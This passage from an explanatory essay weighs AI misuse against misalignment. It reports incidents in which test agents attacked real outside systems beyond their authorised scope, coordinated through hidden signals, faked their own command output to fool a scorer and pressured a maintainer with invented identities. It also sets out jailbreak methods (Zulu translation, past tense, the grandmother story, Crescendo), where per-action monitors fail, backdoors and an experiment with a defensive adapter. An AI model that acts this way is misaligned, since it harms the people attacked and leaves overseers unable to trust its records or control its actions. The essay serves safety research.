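The METR team's findings have limits, most of which the team lists. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. The agreed scope left out the models' training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attacks on its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers say the unexplained cuts were not important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the main model and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

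The amount of material was a more basic difficulty. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours per transcript, or some 65 working years for all 1,300. The team had six days on site, so it had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

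These copies made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The copy summarising this did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the copies lied on purpose, but are not confident that they would have noticed such lies.

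This is close to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, except that people could understand most of the individual actions once somebody had found and explained them. The difficulty was finding them, because there was more to read than people could get through.

### The perfect grader on both attacks

Suppose that G, the perfect harmlessness grader from the thought experiment, had checked every reply and action before it took effect.

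A G limited to single exchanges would have had trouble with the early steps of the GTG-1002 attack. Scanning a company's systems is the start of a crime unless the company ordered the scan, and the operators had lied about whether it did. The harm came from combining answers that each looked harmless, and the cover story made this problem worse. G would probably have done better later in the attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, which a client would be unlikely to order as part of a defensive test.

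A grader that could see the whole campaign would have had much more evidence. The operators were attacking many organisations in several countries at once, at times with several operations per second, and taking data from those they got into. Anthropic's own detection, though imperfect, relied on a sustained pattern of this kind. But even this grader would sometimes need information from outside the records to tell whether the target had agreed to a test.

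With OpenAI's agents, single actions were more revealing. The instructions limited each agent to one vulnerability in one target, so using a stranger's credentials on another company's live service plainly violated them. G would have had all the information it needed. OpenAI tried a real counterpart to G, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

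A grader that judged each action separately would still have missed the cooperation. Creating a folder with an odd name looks harmless on its own, even if the name is a message to hundreds of other agents. One agent might find a password, a second might post instructions, and a third might use both. A grader following the whole group could have intervened before the break-in began. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for.

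About 7% of the transcripts also contained small, successful tests in which an agent faked the output of its own commands, which threatens any grader that relies on the record. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people. Still, the agents had begun to falsify the evidence of their own actions, whereas the spies could lie only in what they told Claude.

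People could recognise the harm in both attacks. Anthropic lacked a fact about its customers. At OpenAI, the agents often gave the right verdict but went ahead anyway, and in June the staff had an accurate alert but let the test continue. Better grading would have helped most in OpenAI's training runs, which had rewarded the wrong behaviour. On this evidence, a perfect grader would have helped more against the misaligned agents than against the hostile users.

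### Refusals, bans and vetting

Refusal training made the spies' work harder, since they had to invent a story and split up their tasks. Vetting would have tested that story, because a real security firm can prove who it is and show that its clients agreed to a test, although a state could set up a front company. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

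None of this applies well to the agents. The customer was OpenAI itself, so there was nobody to vet and no account to close. Refusing the request would have been wrong, because the developer had good reason to ask for an attack on a test program. Ordinary safety training didn't prevent what the agents did next, either. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards, but Wijk and colleagues note that this version had not been trained to comply with everything, and it still took part. The nearest equivalent to a ban came in late July, when OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. The shutdown took several days, and OpenAI didn't find and stop one more version from the same family until July 29. Still, a developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, which no company can do to a group of spies.

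Filters built against misuse might have stopped the agents by accident. OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym replies, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many steps of the attack. But ExploitGym asks for working exploits, so the same filters would have prevented the attack largely by blocking the test itself, even for agents doing the task honestly.

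A change in instructions may have mattered more. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. The result is encouraging for customers but less relevant to research models, which companies often run without that software or those instructions.

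### Why a test without filters is not misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident within weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to find out what a criminal could do with them. From July 25 to 28, it ran 122 attempts at cyber challenges. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple.

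In one case, agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The attempts failed and no real-world harm is known, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This was not misuse, because the testers wanted a solution to a challenge and had no wish to deceive a stranger. The institute had removed the protections against misuse, but those protections exist to stop users who want to cause harm, and removing them did not give the testers that aim. If the testers had told the agents to pressure the maintainer, the same messages would have been misuse.

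It is less certain whether this was misalignment. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as Pinsent Masons notes, had not explicitly told them what was prohibited there. Its paper describes the targets as "in practice" real, which doesn't settle whether the agents thought they were part of the exercise. If an agent could not have known that the maintainer was a real person, it made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake. If it could have known, its use of false identities counts as misalignment, even though the test was meant to measure the danger from hostile users.

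## Should the two threats be treated as one?

In the AI Security Institute's tests, the right label for a set of deceptive messages depended on what the testers had asked for and what the agents could have known. Richard Ngo thinks safety researchers give such questions too much weight. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by giving them a goal and leaving them to pursue it, and that events will then look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

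Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, found the categories less helpful for thinking about specific scenarios. In one scenario she considers likely, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about. She defines misuse as harm that people wanted and misalignment as harm that the AI wanted, but in this scenario neither the people nor the AI needs to want the harm.

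If the same countermeasures worked against both adversaries, Shah and colleagues would lose their main reason for separating the two threats.

### Three pairs of technical problems

Ngo supports his claim by pairing problems from the two fields, and gives each pair only a sentence or two. Some pairings are more convincing than others.

He first pairs monitoring users with monitoring models because both need much of the same infrastructure. Suppose a coding model plants a security hole in one session out of 10,000, and a million customers each use it once a week. About 100 sessions a week contain a hole, each with a different customer. A developer who sorts the logs by model version may notice 100 similar flaws, but sorting by customer shows nothing unusual. If a single customer asks 50 questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, the questions hardly change the model's averages but stand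 out in that customer's account. The same logs and reviewers can serve both purposes if the developer searches the logs both by customer and by model version.

Ngo also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants during training and that a trigger sets off, whereas a deceptively aligned model behaves well only until it detects a reason to stop. In both cases, some inputs radically change the model's behaviour.

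*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a case between the two threats. Models trained to write insecure code can also misbehave in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training reduced this misbehaviour in standard tests. But it returned when a later instruction resembled the training context, for instance by telling the model that it writes insecure code. In follow-up tests, GPT-4.1 models trained this way also misbehaved under several instructions that mentioned neither insecure code nor malice, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. Nobody had deliberately planted a trigger, and the effect doesn't require a model that hides its intentions until it has an opportunity to act on them.

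A method that finds such triggers should help against both threats. Developers can plant backdoors to measure how many a method finds. A good score would be weaker evidence that the method works on a deceptive model, because that model's trigger may be a belief, such as that nobody is watching. Many inputs could produce that belief, and a capable model might look for evidence of whether it is being watched. Developers can also guard against backdoors planted by attackers by controlling who supplies the training data, but this doesn't help with a motive that training produced by accident.

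Ngo's last pair is jailbreaks and steganography, where steganography means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. AI systems might pass each other such messages, which Ngo describes as one AI giving another an input that leads it to do something bad. In a jailbreak, the input usually comes from a person.

The comparison works if the receiving model would otherwise have behaved well. At OpenAI, one agent justified joining the attack on Hugging Face partly by what its peers were doing, and better resistance to harmful suggestions might have stopped it from joining. But two copies of a misaligned model don't need to persuade each other. One only has to send the other the location of the password, and the developer then has to detect that message.

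Paraphrasing might help with both threats. A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* says that carefully tuned jailbreaks become much less effective when reworded. Rewording a message should also destroy a code hidden in its choice of words. Paraphrasing would not stop agents that exchange plans openly, as OpenAI's did, or a user whose dangerous request looks innocent in any wording.

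### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Ngo also thinks the distinction is unhelpful for governance, because each category contains very different threats. He expects most of the worst biological weapons to come from militaries, although people often discuss them as misuse by terrorists. Both cases are misuse, but they could call for opposite policies. The terrorist threat is a reason not to release powerful models openly, whereas a military will have AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, and open models might help others to defend themselves. Misalignment varies just as much. A misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a major military uses everywhere.

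Ngo suggests thinking in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. He argues that technical and governance work usually doesn't need to establish whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. He thinks the coalition's size matters more. People who worry about small coalitions fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large ones fear that it will become too concentrated. Ngo hopes that a shared frame will keep these two camps from splitting the field.

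The idea suits cases such as a criminal helping a misaligned model to copy its weights. But it covers fewer cases than the categories it would replace. The user planned the contract fraud to get money, and OpenAI's agents acted to get a passing grade, so neither was clearly trying to seize power.

How to stop the coalition also depends on who leads it. If a person leads it, the police can arrest that person, and the model may remain safe for other customers. If the model leads it, other copies can recruit more people even after the police arrest its human helpers, so the developer has to withdraw the model.

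### Do jailbreaks show that a model is misaligned?

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* connects the threats differently, by treating successful jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment. It argues against the view that capable models will easily acquire human values because training text is full of them.

The writer considers only obvious cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe. The training grades were correct, because no annotator marked such a recipe as a good answer. Even a jailbroken model can apparently identify the request as harmful, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make it refuse. Yet people have obtained harmful answers by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a data file. The writer concludes that models learned narrow cues for refusing instead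 of the simple rule against helping people cause serious harm. That would be goal misgeneralisation, which the writer treats as a form of "inner misalignment".

Several commenters disputed that jailbreaks show a model has bad values. In one well-known jailbreak, the user says that their late grandmother used to sing them to sleep with the recipe for napalm. If this were true, repeating the recipe would do little further harm. The commenter who raised the example thinks the model judges reasonably but believes a story that almost no person would. Another compared this to the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation. A third answered that many jailbreaks, such as strings of gibberish, don't rely on a false belief.

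The commenter who gave the napalm example also argued that a language model can play many characters. Some jailbreaks make it play one that will "Do Anything Now". The helpful assistant may still have good values, but it is no longer the character answering. The writer replied that safety depends on the whole system, so a developer still has an unsafe product if any user can replace its well-behaved assistant with a different character.

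Jailbreaks therefore provide mixed evidence. A model that believes the grandmother story makes something close to a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because it has no way to check the story. A model that recognises a nerve agent recipe and supplies it because the request is in the past tense comes closer to misalignment. Researchers could sort jailbreaks by asking the model in the same conversation whether its answer was harmful and whether it believed the user's story. Mariaccia and colleagues did a rough version of the first check when they compared models' labels with their answers.

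Even a clear case of misgeneralised refusal doesn't show that the model has a harmful aim of its own. It shows that a user can get the model to comply with a harmful request, but it gives little evidence of what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. The writer accepts that stopping jailbreaks after years of trial and error would likewise be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

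### One add-on tested against both threats

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) tests whether the same training can help with both problems. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained small add-ons on jailbreaks that had succeeded and harmful requests that had failed, but the add-ons did poorly against jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They then left out harmful requests and jailbreaks and used examples of good conduct instead.

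Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. Most were stories about an AI character, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advised someone facing a dilemma. The conversations focused on honesty, human oversight and an AI's self-interest. The same process produced a control set of similar size from an invented handbook on careful work, which contained no ethics.

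One version of the add-on is a small correction to the model's weights. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one correction on each set of documents and subtracted the control from the other:

new weights = old weights + α × (constitution correction − handbook correction)

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the model learned from the style of the documents. The number α, 1 by default, sets the strength, and a company could raise it for a suspicious user. This version has about one parameter for every 10,000 in the model. A second version changes the model's internal activity instead.

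The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the add-ons with two standing instructions, one a short order to refuse harmful requests and the other a summary of the constitution. They also tried refusal steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguishes harmful requests it refuses from harmless ones it answers.

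Lower numbers in the table are better, except for coding. The fixed jailbreaks are four prewritten ways to disguise harmful requests. Crescendo starts with an innocent topic and escalates over many messages, while ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through related subjects. In the leaking test, the model works as an email agent and can leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced.

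| Defence | Fixed jailbreaks succeeding | Crescendo succeeding | ActorAttack succeeding | Responses that leak information | Refusal score on safe requests | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 99% | 95% | 39% | 5% | 46% |
| Safety instruction | 13% | 96% | 90% | 41% | 10% | 44% |
| Constitution summary | 12% | 99% | 92% | 21% | 13% | 45% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 91% | 88% | 8% | 15% | 44% |
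| Handbook correction alone | 48% | 98% | 89% | 41% | 9% | 39% |
| Constitutional adapter (weights) | 4% | 75% | 59% | 3% | 24% | 25% |

The last two rows are averages of three training runs, which differed considerably. The adapter's refusal score on safe requests ranged from 12% to 40%.

The adapter had the best result in every test of harm, but Crescendo attacks still succeeded about three times out of four. The adapter also made the model refuse many more safe requests and solve little more than half as many coding tasks. The version that changes internal activity preserved coding ability much better, but its results varied more between runs.

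Standing instructions lost their effect when the attack came long after them. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and a fixed jailbreak. With enough of this text, the instructed models did worse than a model with no instruction. The adapters, which act on every token, kept working.

### Whether a shared remedy shows a shared problem

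The experiment gives Ngo some support, because examples about an AI's own conduct made a model harder for users to jailbreak. But the two failures could still have different causes, since a model that becomes more reluctant to do anything questionable will both give less help to criminals and leak fewer emails, even if it did those things for unrelated reasons.

Two of Lowet and Kurzeja's results fit this explanation. Refusal steering, which they derived only from requests, reduced leaking from 39% to 8%, and the adapter made the model refuse more safe requests. But they also found that the directions learned by the second version of the add-on were almost unrelated to the refusal direction, so it had not simply relearned refusal.

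Loss of skill is another possible explanation. In the version that changes internal activity, even the handbook add-on, which contained no ethics, cut leaking by 19 to 28 percentage points. It also reduced the model's accuracy in using software tools from 78% to 45%. The test counts a leak only if the model sends the information through its tools, so a model that uses tools badly will leak less. Loss of skill explains the weight-based adapter's result less well, because the handbook correction to the weights lowered tool accuracy by about 10 points without reducing leaks.

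The adapter didn't help with every kind of misalignment either. In a separate set of simulated conversations, a judge model rated behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The weight-based adapter lowered the score for helping with cyber, biological or chemical harm from 7.0 to about 2.5. Unfaithful reasoning fell only from 7.8 to about 7.2. Self-preservation hardly changed, but it started at 2.0, which left little room for improvement. The constitution add-ons without the subtraction made self-preservation worse by one to two points.

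The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the effects in the three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who could examine the adapter and optimise against it, or compare adapters with training the whole model on the same material. The results do not show whether an adapter would add much to a leading model that has already had extensive training of this kind.

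### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Countermeasures can also reduce one threat while worsening the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about future systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. A criminal can't carry out a complicated plan with a system that doesn't reliably do what anyone wants. Alignment techniques make systems predictable and useful, including to people with bad aims.

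Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods in which an AI supplies the feedback. These methods usually aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model's answers more valuable to a terrorist. Training for harmlessness, which includes refusals, counteracts this, but jailbreaks and further training can defeat it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a model without enough training in helpfulness and honesty would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to refuse.

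The risk of misuse depends heavily on how well refusals work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that helpfulness training raises a criminal's chance of getting a usable answer from 5% to 80%. If refusal training then blocks 95% of such requests, the chance falls to 4%, slightly below the original 5%. If jailbreaks instead get half of the requests through, the chance is 40%, eight times the original.

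The tradeoff is avoidable in principle. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that a completely aligned system, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on whose goals the system shares. A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally could not ignore any of those interests. They also suggest giving systems goals with clear limits, or building systems that follow learned habits instead of making long plans. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over without being fully controllable.

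They see robustness research as a promising exception, because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without making the model more obedient. If it succeeded, it could prevent misuse through jailbreaks. But a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect, so robustness could indirectly increase the danger from misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that developers should stop working on alignment. A technique that slightly increases misuse may still be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the risk of a takeover. They acknowledge that their argument is speculative, and it covers only a few techniques. But it gives a good reason to estimate the two risks separately, since a developer with a single estimate for both could miss a rise in one.

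It also answers part of Ngo's case. Two threats can share some countermeasures and still belong in separate categories. Shah and colleagues note that much of their technical work will also help with structural risks, which they still treat separately. The distinction would be hard to defend only if nearly all countermeasures helped with both threats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures, such as reducing the race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments before release, may often help with both.

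### Misuse by the people in charge

The usual definition of misuse leaves out harm that the developer's own leaders intend. Buck Shlegeris, who helped write Redwood Research's plan for managing misuse by customers, treats this as a separate threat. He says "misuse" covers both weak groups that gain dangerous abilities, such as terrorists with a biological weapon, and powerful people who gain far more power over everyone else. For example, the head of an AI company might try to become a dictator, or a government might use AI to make its rule permanent.

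Safeguards against customers do little to stop misuse by people who control an AI company. A chief executive can order staff to switch off the classifiers or train a version of the model that never refuses. A government can take control of the company. Protecting the weights from thieves doesn't help either, because these people have permission to use them. Shlegeris recommends security measures aimed at insiders and more transparency about what happens inside AI companies. He also warns that companies may present their work on preventing misuse by terrorists as if it addressed all misuse.

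Robust refusals could still help a little. If the ordinary model refuses to plan a coup, the executive needs a special version, and the company can require several people to approve access to it, any of whom might object or warn others. This requirement works only while the executive cannot overrule it, and it wouldn't prevent less obvious abuses, such as surveillance of critics.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise the same concern about designers, who can retrain a well-behaved model to serve their own goals. Refusal training may therefore leave the people who control it as the main risk.

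A model could in theory resist misuse by refusing harmful orders from anyone and resisting attempts to retrain it. But if its values were wrong, the same resistance would prevent honest developers from correcting it. Many safety researchers therefore want models to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, but corrigibility also makes it easier for the wrong people to repurpose them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether a model's tendency to preserve its goals could reduce misuse without raising the risk of an AI takeover too much.

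Ngo's view is more helpful with insiders than with ordinary customers. An executive could have someone plant a backdoor that makes the model secretly obey him. The model would look misaligned to everyone else in the company, and investigators would need to find the trigger before they knew whether a person was responsible.

### Same cause, same remedy, same evidence

Whether misuse and misalignment are one problem depends on whether they are compared by cause, remedy or standard of evidence.

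The two threats share some causes. A model may refuse a request in English but not in Zulu, or behave well until an instruction resembles its old training data, because it learned something narrower than its developers intended. Other causes are specific to one threat. Correcting the grades a model receives in training can remove its incentive to cheat, but it doesn't change a criminal's motive to misuse it.

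Each remedy has to be judged separately. Good logs help with both problems, but account bans help only with hostile users. Training models to obey may reduce misalignment but make it easier for the people in charge to misuse them.

The two threats differ most in how a developer can show that its defences work. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model all fail. If real attackers use similar methods, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of their attempts will succeed. Suppose the model also behaves well in 1,000 tests for misalignment. The same calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Lowet and Kurzeja call misalignment intrinsically harder to assess because models may recognise an evaluation. A misaligned model may also have a reason to hide what it can do, unlike paid red-teamers, who have good reason to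 show what they can do.

A developer could use one adapter or one set of logs against both threats, but would need separate arguments that each is under control. For jailbreaks, it would have to show that the red team's attacks resembled those of real criminals. For misalignment, it would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.
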